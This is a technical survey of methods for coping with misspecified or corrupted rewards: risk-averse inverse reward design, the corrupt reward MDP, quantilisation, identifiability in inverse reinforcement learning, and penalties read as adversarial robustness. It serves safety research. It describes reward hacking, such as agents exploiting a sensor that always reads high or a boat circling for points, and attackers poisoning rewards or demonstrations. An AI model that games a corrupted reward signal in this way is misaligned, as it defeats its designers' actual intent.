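The planner can choose the worst reward once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Choosing separately is more cautious because, as Gadot and colleagues explain, it treats errors in different states as unrelated, but it worked much better in the tests of inverse reward design. The researchers attribute this to sampling. A planner that picks one worst reward per trajectory needs a single sample that gives every unfamiliar terrain a low reward. With ten such terrains, each equally likely to be good or bad, only about one sample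 in a thousand would do this. If the planner picks the worst reward at each step, one low-reward sample per terrain is enough. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also works step by step, applying a risk measure over the posterior at every stage of the value calculation.

### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a compromise. They measure risk by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior. Their objective mixes it with the overall average:

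$$\max_\psi\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle\psi,R\rangle\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\langle\psi,R\rangle\big].$$

For sampled rewards $R_i$ with probabilities $p_i$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{\sigma}\ \Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\max\{0,\ \sigma-\langle\psi,R_i\rangle\}\Big),$$

which makes the whole problem a linear program over occupancy measures. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the policy for the mean reward. With $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha$ close to 1, the result is the max-min policy over the samples. In the lava example with $\alpha=0.9$, crossing has a CVaR of −12 and a mean of −2, so the robot crosses only if $\lambda$ is above 0.7.

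The older *value at risk* is the return that the policy reaches with probability $\alpha$. Optimising it is NP-hard, and it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) includes an environment where this matters. A robot can cut through a grey region of uncertain value, with a 5% chance of a reward of −500, a 5% chance of −40 and a 20% chance of 0. Otherwise the reward is 40 or 50, and the average reward across all outcomes is +5. At $\alpha=0.9$, the value at risk is 0, which doesn't reflect the possible losses, while the CVaR is −270.

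Brown and colleagues tested the mixture on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Neglecting a machine is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. With 2,000 sampled rewards, the policy optimized for the mean reward never replaced a part. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes replaced them in machines of the middle two of four ages. Policies between these two gave up a little average return but did much better in the worst cases.

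The linear program needs a finite model of the environment. Javed and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network with the same objective. After each batch of experience, they score the current policy under every sampled reward and give extra weight to the rewards under which it does worst. In one test, which closely resembles the lava problem, a robot arm learned from five human comparisons between demonstrations, none of which showed the arm entering a certain region. The posterior therefore included rewards that strongly favoured the region and others that strongly penalised it. The arm then had to work in new layouts where the region sometimes lay between it and the goal. On average, a policy trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 of 200 steps in the region and 94.5 at the target, while the risk-averse policy spent 1.7 and 102.0. The difference at the target is small given how much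 the runs varied. Training also became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to zero. In the grey-region task, the policy trained for CVaR alone did worse than the one with $\lambda=0.2$ on both the average and the CVaR.

### What risk is measured against

Adding a constant to every trajectory's features doesn't change the posterior or the policy that is best on average, but it can change a max-min policy, as in the three-action example. Suppose the lava robot scores each route by how much better it is than crossing the lava. Crossing scores 0 under every reward, while going around scores 7 if lava is bad and −13 if lava is good. The worst case is 0 for crossing and −13 for going around, so a max-min robot crosses the lava. If it measures returns against going around instead, crossing scores −7 or 13, and the robot goes around. The baseline scores 0 under every reward, so a max-min planner chooses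 another option only if it is better than the baseline under every sampled reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. The first uses the starting state, which encourages the robot to stay where it is when rewards are very uncertain. The second uses the average features from training, which encourages the robot to do something similar to what the designer saw and approved. The third compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward. The training baseline worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

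Minimax regret counts a missed bonus as a loss, so the robot in the lava example would cross with probability 0.65, which a cautious designer would probably not want.

When demonstrations are available, the method of Brown and colleagues can use the demonstrator's return as the baseline. They tested this on a grid of white and red cells where the only demonstration stayed on white. The policy with the best CVaR of raw returns took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the shortcut was quicker. When returns were measured relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red cells entirely.

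### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on random grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with the share for a robot that optimized the proxy reward as written.

In two simple conditions, the robot could directly observe indicators of the terrain, and the researchers picked the proxies at random. One condition tested for side effects by adding a lava indicator that was never active in training. The other imitated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other, so a robot that literally followed a proxy based on the second sensor would go to the lava. Because the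 two sensors were interchangeable in training, the posterior contained rewards that relied on either one, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed. The method reliably avoided lava in both conditions.

In the two harder conditions, the robot saw 50 numbers for each cell instead of terrain indicators. The numbers were drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain. The designer forgot that lava existed, and the intended proxy gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the *raw observations* condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. Lava produced combinations of numbers that the examples had not covered, so the sampled rewards gave it different values and the robot avoided it. The results were similar to those with indicators.

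In the *classifier* condition, a program labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy reward depended on those labels. Every method did much worse. A literal robot had a good chance of finding at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as a target. The inference also became harder, because the robot had to use a reward that was linear in the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on labels.

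### More environments and more questions

The posterior is only as informative as the training environments, so most extensions try to get more information from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The method multiplies the likelihoods of the proxies to get a single posterior, and the robot plans with the posterior mean. In the running example, a second proxy that sent the robot around the lava on the new map would leave almost no doubt that lava is bad.

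Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with the usual practice of tuning one reward for all environments at once. They ran studies with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. It still had lower regret when the jointly designed reward got the same Bayesian treatment, so much of the benefit came from dividing up the task. The advantage largely disappeared when each environment contained all five terrain features or only two of them. The researchers also showed participants the correct trajectory, which real designers would have to work out.

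A finished proxy reward mostly shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) also ask the designer about inferior behaviours. In their example, Alice is designing an agent to buy flights. She would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. The best choice in training is a \$7 nonstop daytime flight, and she gets the agent to choose it by penalising price and stopovers, without noticing that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The method then asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One leads to a \$6 overnight flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice of the \$8 flight reveals the missing penalty.

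The method picks the questions whose answers it estimates will be most informative. In simulations, as few as five questions about small sets of rewards, even chosen at random, led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. But questions about behaviour on a map without lava cannot reveal the value of lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the environments as well.

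*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats the designer's reward as evidence about the intended one for a simulated car that has to merge into another lane. After the designer writes each proxy reward, the method searches for the traffic scene that would be most informative about the true reward and asks the designer to revise the proxy for it. The current reward tended to fail in these scenes, although the method doesn't look for failures directly. In one scene, it led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed on random scenes or on scenes that a simple formula rated as difficult. In some of the most useful scenes, the car broke none of the seven rules used to count violations but, for example, narrowly missed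 another car.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions with cautious planning. The agent groups the environments it encounters in use into batches and asks the same question about each environment in a batch. With simulated answers, the agent identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. When asking about only a single environment, it came close to optimal after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. When each new batch introduced unfamiliar features, learning took about 40 answers. Subtracting the variance of the reward from its mean worked better than planning for the worst case. But while the reward was still uncertain, the cautious agents often stayed near the start instead of heading for the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

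*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also treats the proxy as a starting point. It uses human feedback to correct the proxy, and assumes that the proxy errs by scoring behaviour too high. In tests with proxies that wrongly gave good behaviour a low score, the method still beat other ways of repairing the proxy in a grid world, and it needed less data than learning a reward from scratch in a pandemic simulation. Unlike inverse reward design, it needs feedback before it can correct the proxy.

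### When the assumptions fail

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward works well in training, apart from random errors. Suppose grass really costs 1 and Alice chose the dirt route by mistake. The robot then assigns 88% probability to the wrong cost with $\beta=1$, and 99.8% with $\beta=3$. Separate proxies can make this worse, because the model treats their errors as independent. If Alice repeats the mistake on five similar maps with $\beta=1$, the odds against the true cost grow to about 22,000 to 1. There is little evidence on how often real designers make such systematic errors. The Lavaland experiments and the tests of active queries had no human designers, and the studies with people were small or gave participants the right answer.

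The robot must also know which proxies and environments the designer considered. If Alice only looked at proxies that led to the dirt route, her choice isn't evidence about the true reward for grass, but the robot would still conclude that this reward is probably low. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* examines such errors in a lava grid world, where the robot is wrong about which paths a person could have chosen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the opposite assumption about environments, that the proxy doesn't depend on them once the true reward is fixed. This might describe a designer who writes down general goals without testing them. A zero weight on lava could then be evidence that lava is harmless, and a robot using inverse reward design would wrongly ignore it.

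The most serious failure occurs when none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. For example, if terrain is described by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no linear reward describes what Alice wants. This failure does not show up in the posterior. When Mindermann and colleagues ran their method on the false assumption that the true reward was linear, the posterior ended up with little uncertainty about the reward, but regret in new environments was still high. More interaction may not help. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can go on making mistakes indefinitely.

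The model fails completely when the source is malicious, because an attacker chooses a reward that leads to bad behaviour in training. In the seven-action example, inverse reward design would take the poisoned reward as evidence that the attacker's target, $a_4$, is good. With $\beta=1$, the demonstration approximation and equal prior probabilities, it rates the poisoned reward as almost 800 times as likely as the true one. The defence of Banihashem and colleagues leads to the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Cautious planning does not help, because it makes the robot cautious about whatever was missing from training, and $a_4$ was present.

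## Inferring rewards from behaviour when the reward channel is corrupted

Inverse reward design learns from the reward the designer wrote, so it can do little when that reward is corrupt. An agent can instead use evidence that doesn't pass through the reward channel, such as people's behaviour or their opinions of situations the agent isn't currently in. This evidence can expose a false reward, but it has errors of its own, and the agent needs a model of the people who supply it.

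### The corrupt reward MDP

In the corrupt reward MDP, the formal model of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, an agent in a state $s$ with true reward $R(s)$ observes

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(R(s)),$$

where $C$ is the corruption function.

All rewards are between 0 and 1. A reliable state has $C_s(r)=r$, while a shower that short-circuits the robot's reward sensor has $C_s(r)=1$ for every $r$. The agent doesn't know the true reward function $R$ or the corruption function $C$, only a set of possible pairs. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret in total true reward over $t$ steps.

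Their no-free-lunch theorem makes precise the earlier claim that an agent can't learn the true reward without assumptions. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1-R(s)$ and a different corruption function produces exactly the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total of $G$ in the original, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror image. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The best possible total in the mirror image is then $t-m$, and the agent's two regrets add up to

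$$(M-G)+\big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)=M-m.$$

At least one of them is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more, and $M-m$ is what the worst policy loses in the original.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even then, an agent that maximises the observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. If $n$ states are at risk of corruption and at least two of them can be corrupt, either agent can lose $1-1/n$ per step in the long run, which is 0.9 when $n = 10$.

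The agent sees the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower gives a false reading of 1, no observation elsewhere can contradict it, and repeated visits produce the same reading. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent settles on the one with the most promising reading. But in some possible environment, that reading is false and the best state is one that looked poor.

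### Learning about one state from another

An agent with *decoupled feedback* can receive information about a state's reward without being in that state. In state $s$, it gets a report $\hat R_s(s')$ on the reward of some state $s'$. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower achieves nothing. A corrupt state can falsify any report the agent receives there, but not the reports it receives in other states.

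Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives readings for both states. Both times, the readings are 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. They must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent receives a reading only for the state it is in. If it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, it can rule out only $(1,0)$, so the true rewards could still be $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$.

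Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, at most $q$ reports are false, so the majority is right. Two reports were enough in the example only because they agreed. The Bayesian agent's average regret per step then falls to zero. In the proof, however, the agent explores at random, and the bound on its learning time grows exponentially with the distance between states.

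Some sources of evidence meet this condition more easily than others. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is back in the laboratory, where its sensors are known to work. Stories about what people value can reach the agent almost anywhere. Demonstrations are a borderline case because a person's choice in one state mostly reveals the value of states a few steps away. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources.

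The theorem also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but a supervisor with a consistent bias will give the same wrong answer everywhere, and a majority vote will select that answer.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no outside evidence can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. *Quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. If the list has $N$ states and at most $q$ of them are corrupt, the agent earns a true reward of at least $\delta$ with probability $1-q/N$ or more. Its long-run regret per step is therefore at most

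$$1-\delta\Big(1-\frac{q}{N}\Big).$$

A higher threshold promises more reward but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt state more likely to be chosen. If at least a share $1-\delta$ of all states reaches any threshold $\delta$, the best choice is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which gives a bound of

$$1-\big(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\big)^2.$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. Under similar assumptions, the reward maximiser and the Bayesian agent could both have regret close to 1.

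Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax is a common method of random exploration that is more likely to choose actions that look better.

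| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did much better with two or four goals, earning close to the 0.6 and 0.72 that choosing uniformly at random among the corrupt and goal tiles would give. With one goal, a uniform choice would give 0.45, but the quantiliser earned much less at the two higher thresholds. Individual runs varied widely because each agent eventually picks one tile and stays on it permanently.

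The random choice must be among different sources of reward. If most actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that explores with random actions will keep ending up there. The same problem arises when the agent can't stay in one place and has to choose among policies, since many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general quantiliser that picks among policies that get their reward from separate groups of states. Its guarantee is often weak, because an agent that must travel between rewarding states earns little from each. The method also requires evaluating every policy, which is impractical.

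Quantilisation works best when there are many legitimate ways to score well and they score nearly as high as the corrupt ones. The boat race may be such a case. Going in circles scored only about 20 percent more than racing properly, so Everitt and colleagues expect that giving up about that much observed reward would let the agent choose from many winning routes.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

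Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids the reward channel altogether by inferring the reward from what a demonstrator does. It needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward leads to their actions. Three are common:

- Under *optimality*, the demonstrator always takes a best action.
- Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, so better actions are more likely and costly mistakes are rare.
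- Under *maximum causal entropy*, the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that, whichever model the learner uses, many rewards fit the same behaviour, even if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. This problem is called *partial identifiability*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. When the reward $R(s,a,s')$ can also depend on the next state $s'$, only two kinds of change to the reward leave the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator unchanged.

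*Potential shaping* adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the difference in expected return between any two policies stays the same. *$S'$-redistribution* changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its average for each state and action. It also allows any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen.

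An optimal demonstrator reveals even less, because its behaviour can't expose a reward change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes how consistently a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses the best actions, but not which policies are better. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

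This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. For the original hallway robot, shaping with $\Phi=10$ in the kitchen and 0 in the hallway raises the reward for moving to the kitchen from 0 to 9 and lowers the reward for staying there from 1 to 0. Moving immediately still returns $0.1\times 9=0.9$ and waiting still returns 0.2, so no demonstration can distinguish the two rewards. If somebody then adds a way back from the kitchen to the hallway, the inferred reward for that step could be 0, because the demonstrations contain no information about it. A robot with the shaped reward would then go back and forth, collecting 9 each time it entered the kitchen. It would expect a return of about 4.7 but earn a true return of 0.

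Extra knowledge can sometimes remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a policy known to have zero expected reward in every state. This rules out shaping, because any non-zero potential would give that policy a non-zero expected reward in some state. Demonstrations in several environments, or from people with different discount factors, also narrow the possible rewards.

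### Acting on incomplete feedback

How much ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the inferred reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build a general method on this observation. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. A demonstration by an expert who is at most $t$ worse than optimal, for example, means that

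$$\langle\psi^E,R\rangle\ \ge\ \max_\psi\langle\psi,R\rangle-t,$$

where $\psi^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. Preferences between trajectories add linear inequalities, as before, and the plausible set $\mathcal R$ contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint.

An *application* consists of a set of possible outputs $x$ and a loss $L(R,x)$, which is how much output $x$ would cost if $R$ were the true reward. The output could be a policy, a prediction or a reward function. Lazzati and Metelli choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss, and call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application:

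$$\mathcal I=\min_x\ \max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ L(R,x).$$

If the output is a policy and the loss is its regret, this is the minimax-regret criterion again. Most IRL algorithms instead pick a reward from the plausible set and treat it as true, without estimating how large the loss could be if it is wrong. If the uninformativeness is too high for the purpose, no output can guarantee an acceptable loss, and the learner needs more feedback or stronger assumptions.

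The best reward function to output is sometimes one that cannot be the true reward. Suppose there are three actions and the plausible set contains two candidates for the true reward, $(1,0,0.5)$ and $(0,1,0.5)$. The learner must output a reward function, and an agent will then take the action that this function ranks highest. Outputting either candidate risks a loss of 1. Outputting $(0,0,1)$, which is not in the set, makes the agent take the third action, which loses 0.5 in both cases. Adding all mixtures of the two candidates to the set would not help, because no mixture ranks the third action strictly above the other two.

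The best reward to output is a *Chebyshev centre*, a point whose largest distance to any point in the set is as small as possible. Such a point can lie outside even a convex set. One example is the solid with corners at $(1,1,1)$, $(-1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Every coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, so only $(0,0,0)$ is within 1 of all the corners. But the coordinates of every point in the solid add up to at least 1, so $(0,0,0)$ is outside it.

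If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, choosing the Chebyshev centre instead of an arbitrary reward from the set can at most halve the worst-case loss. For planning, the gain can be much larger. Suppose the learner knows only that the first action is optimal. A reward that makes all actions equally good fits this, but an agent that receives it may choose any action. A reward under which only the first action is optimal has zero loss, whichever reward in the set is true.

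Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for predicting how much better one policy is than another under the true reward. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return, $M$ and $m$, across all plausible rewards and predicts the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$. The uninformativeness is $(M-m)/2$. Finding $M$ and finding $m$ are both convex problems, which Rob-ReL solves approximately by taking small steps to improve the objective while penalising violated constraints.

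With high probability, the algorithm's prediction error is at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. In tasks with $H$ steps, the number of recorded trajectories needed for each policy grows no faster than $|S||A|H^5/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\xi$ is the slack in the constraints, so some reward must satisfy all of them with at least $\xi$ to spare. The algorithm must also explore each demonstrator's environment, which can take up to $|S|$ times as many trajectories. Because no policy beats the optimum, a demonstration constraint can have slack only if $t$ is above zero, so the guarantee does not cover the usual case where the expert is assumed to be perfectly optimal.

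In their experiment, a simulated person called Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to predict how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL calculated a range of −0.62 to 1.02 and predicted 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. A prediction based on an arbitrary plausible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Rob-ReL's prediction was fairly close, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. The researchers gave the algorithm exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test how well it works with limited data.

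### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Stronger assumptions about the demonstrator make the feedback look more informative, but false assumptions can exclude the true reward, and the computed uninformativeness will not show whether this has happened. Real people don't follow any of the three standard models exactly, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model will be free of error. We therefore need to know how much a small error matters.

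Skalse and Abate first show that how much error can be tolerated depends on the learner's model of the demonstrator. The optimality model tolerates none. The Boltzmann model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. It recovers the full ranking of policies only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, though the learner may be wrong about $\beta$. The maximum-entropy model also recovers the ranking if the only error is in the weight on unpredictability. All three models fail if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

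These results treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5.

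Suppose that a person in the hallway gets a reward of $-9.5$ for moving to the kitchen, 1 for each step spent there, and 0 for waiting. The person's discount factor is 0.9, so moving returns $0.1\times(-9.5)+0.9\times 1=-0.05$, and the person waits. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates that moving would return $0.09\times(-9.5)+0.91\times 1=0.055$ under this reward. It therefore predicts that the person would move, and rules out the true reward because the person waited.

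Correcting the discount factor afterwards doesn't necessarily help, because the learner might have inferred the opposite reward, 9.5 for moving and −1 per step in the kitchen, which also explains waiting at a discount factor of 0.91. At 0.9, a robot with this reward moves, although the person would rather wait. The absolute loss is only 0.05, because the effort and the benefit nearly cancel, but the distance ignores scale and counts this as a complete reversal. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee on the ranking of policies, but doesn't show that typical losses are large. Still, people's discount factors are hard to measure, and published estimates vary widely.

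Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preferences. With $\beta=1$, somebody who values two actions at 0.01 and 0 chooses the first 50.25% of the time, while somebody with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the model or too few observations is enough to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, has this weakness. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a related proof that, for problems with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward parameters.

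One of several responses is to limit how wrong the model can be. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. This covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task, or one who is more or less random than the learner thinks. In the second case, the bound on how far the expert falls short of the learner's ideal grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the bound to a quarter. This is much more reassuring than the results for the discount factor, but it depends on the error being of a harmless kind.

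Another response is to learn the behavioural model from data. Behaviour alone is not enough, because a person who perfectly maximises $R$ acts exactly like one who perfectly minimises $-R$. *Supervised Reward Inference* addresses this by using a training set of demonstrations from the same kind of demonstrator. The method can handle systematic mistakes that no standard model describes, provided that the people in the training set make the same mistakes as the people whose rewards it infers.

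Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the rewards the learner considers, which could rule out the problematic pairs but could also rule out the true reward. For errors in the transition probabilities, they point to an IRL algorithm by Viano and colleagues that plans for the worst environment close to the assumed one.

They also suggest combining demonstrations with different kinds of data. In the hallway, a single question could have distinguished the original reward from the shaped one by asking whether a step spent moving to the kitchen is worth more than a step spent in it. The answer is no under the original reward (0 against 1) and yes under the shaped reward (9 against 0). But people may consider the later benefits of moving when they answer, so interpreting their answers also requires a model of how people answer.

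### Corrupted demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be corrupt, either because the agent misperceives them or because somebody has tampered with them. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which misperception is a threat. It counters some researchers' argument that an agent using IRL has no reason to corrupt its evidence, because it wants to know the true reward. In the example, a robot and a person share two rooms, and whenever the robot is in the second room, a fault makes the person appear to choose that room. The person may prefer the second room, or may prefer the first and often fail to get there. Both explanations predict the same movements, and nothing the robot can see from the first room distinguishes them. If the robot considers a fault unlikely, it stays in the second room for good, which may be the worst thing it could do. The example needs a more elaborate setup than a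 broken reward sensor does, so Everitt and colleagues think demonstrations may be less vulnerable than rewards.

Tampering is especially dangerous for methods that treat every demonstration as a firm constraint. Suppose the true demonstrators always move to the kitchen, but an attacker adds recordings of people waiting in the hallway, which make up 10% of the total. A learner that assumes every demonstration is optimal must conclude that waiting and moving are equally good. Even a very small number of false recordings would have the same effect.

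The constraint for imperfect experts is a simple defence against false recordings. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and at most a share $\kappa$ of the recordings is false, the average behaviour in the recordings is at most $\kappa$ worse than optimal. Setting $t=\kappa$ therefore keeps the true reward in the plausible set. In the hallway, with $\kappa=0.1$, waiting can be better than moving by at most $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11, which is also the maximum regret of a robot that always moves. The protection weakens as the share of false recordings grows. At one half, the constraint allows every possible difference between the two policies, so the demonstrations no longer rule out any rewards.

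## Penalties that guard against the worst reward correlated with a proxy

Engineers often restrain an agent by subtracting a penalty from its return, such as one that grows as the policy departs from behaviour they trust. They can do this without inferring the true reward. Most of these penalties began as practical tricks, but for many of them, maximising the penalised return turns out to solve a max-min problem, in which an imaginary adversary picks the worst reward for the policy from some set. The penalty protects against the rewards in that set. A designer can also start with a set of plausible rewards and derive the penalty from it.

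### From a penalty to an adversary

Suppose the agent maximises $\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle-\tau\,\Omega(\psi)$, where $\hat R$ is the observed reward, $\Omega$ is a convex penalty and $\tau$ is its weight. Subtracting a convex penalty is the same as adding a concave regulariser. A well-behaved convex function is the upper edge of a family of linear functions, so

$$\Omega(\psi)=\max_h\ \langle\psi,h\rangle-\Omega^*(h),$$

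where $\Omega^*$ is another convex function, the conjugate of $\Omega$. Substituting this and writing $R'=\hat R-\tau h$ gives

$$\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle-\tau\,\Omega(\psi)=\min_{R'}\ \langle\psi,R'\rangle+\tau\,\Omega^*\!\Big(\frac{\hat R-R'}{\tau}\Big).$$

On the right, an adversary replaces $\hat R$ with the reward $R'$ that hurts the policy most, but is penalised for the change. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that this holds for the whole planning problem and for any concave regulariser. It also proves that the agent's final policy is optimal under the adversary's final reward.

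The adversary's changes to the reward can have a hard limit. In the norm penalty of Gadot and colleagues, the adversary can change the reward freely up to a distance $\alpha$ but no further.

### What entropy protects against

The most common regulariser is entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds $\tau$ times the entropy to the return, usually to encourage exploration. Apart from a constant, this penalises the distance between the policy and uniformly random choice. Husain and colleagues derive the adversary's price:

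$$\tau\,\max_s\Big(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \exp\frac{\hat R(s,a)-R'(s,a)}{\tau}-1\Big).$$

The exponential makes it very expensive to lower a reward far below its observed value.

In an example with one state, two actions, observed rewards of 1 and 0, and $\tau=1$, the regularised agent picks the first action 73% of the time. The adversary's best response is to change both rewards to 0.62. The average in the formula is then $(1.46+0.54)/2=1$, so the adversary incurs no penalty and the agent is guaranteed 0.62. An agent that always picked the first action would be guaranteed only 0.31.

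The adversary made the two actions equally good, and this happens in larger problems too. Husain and colleagues show that the worst reward has the form $V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V(s')$ for some function $V$ of the state. This is potential shaping applied to a reward of zero, so every policy has the same return under it. The theorem that the agent's policy is optimal for the adversary's reward therefore holds, but we learn little from it in this case because every policy is optimal.

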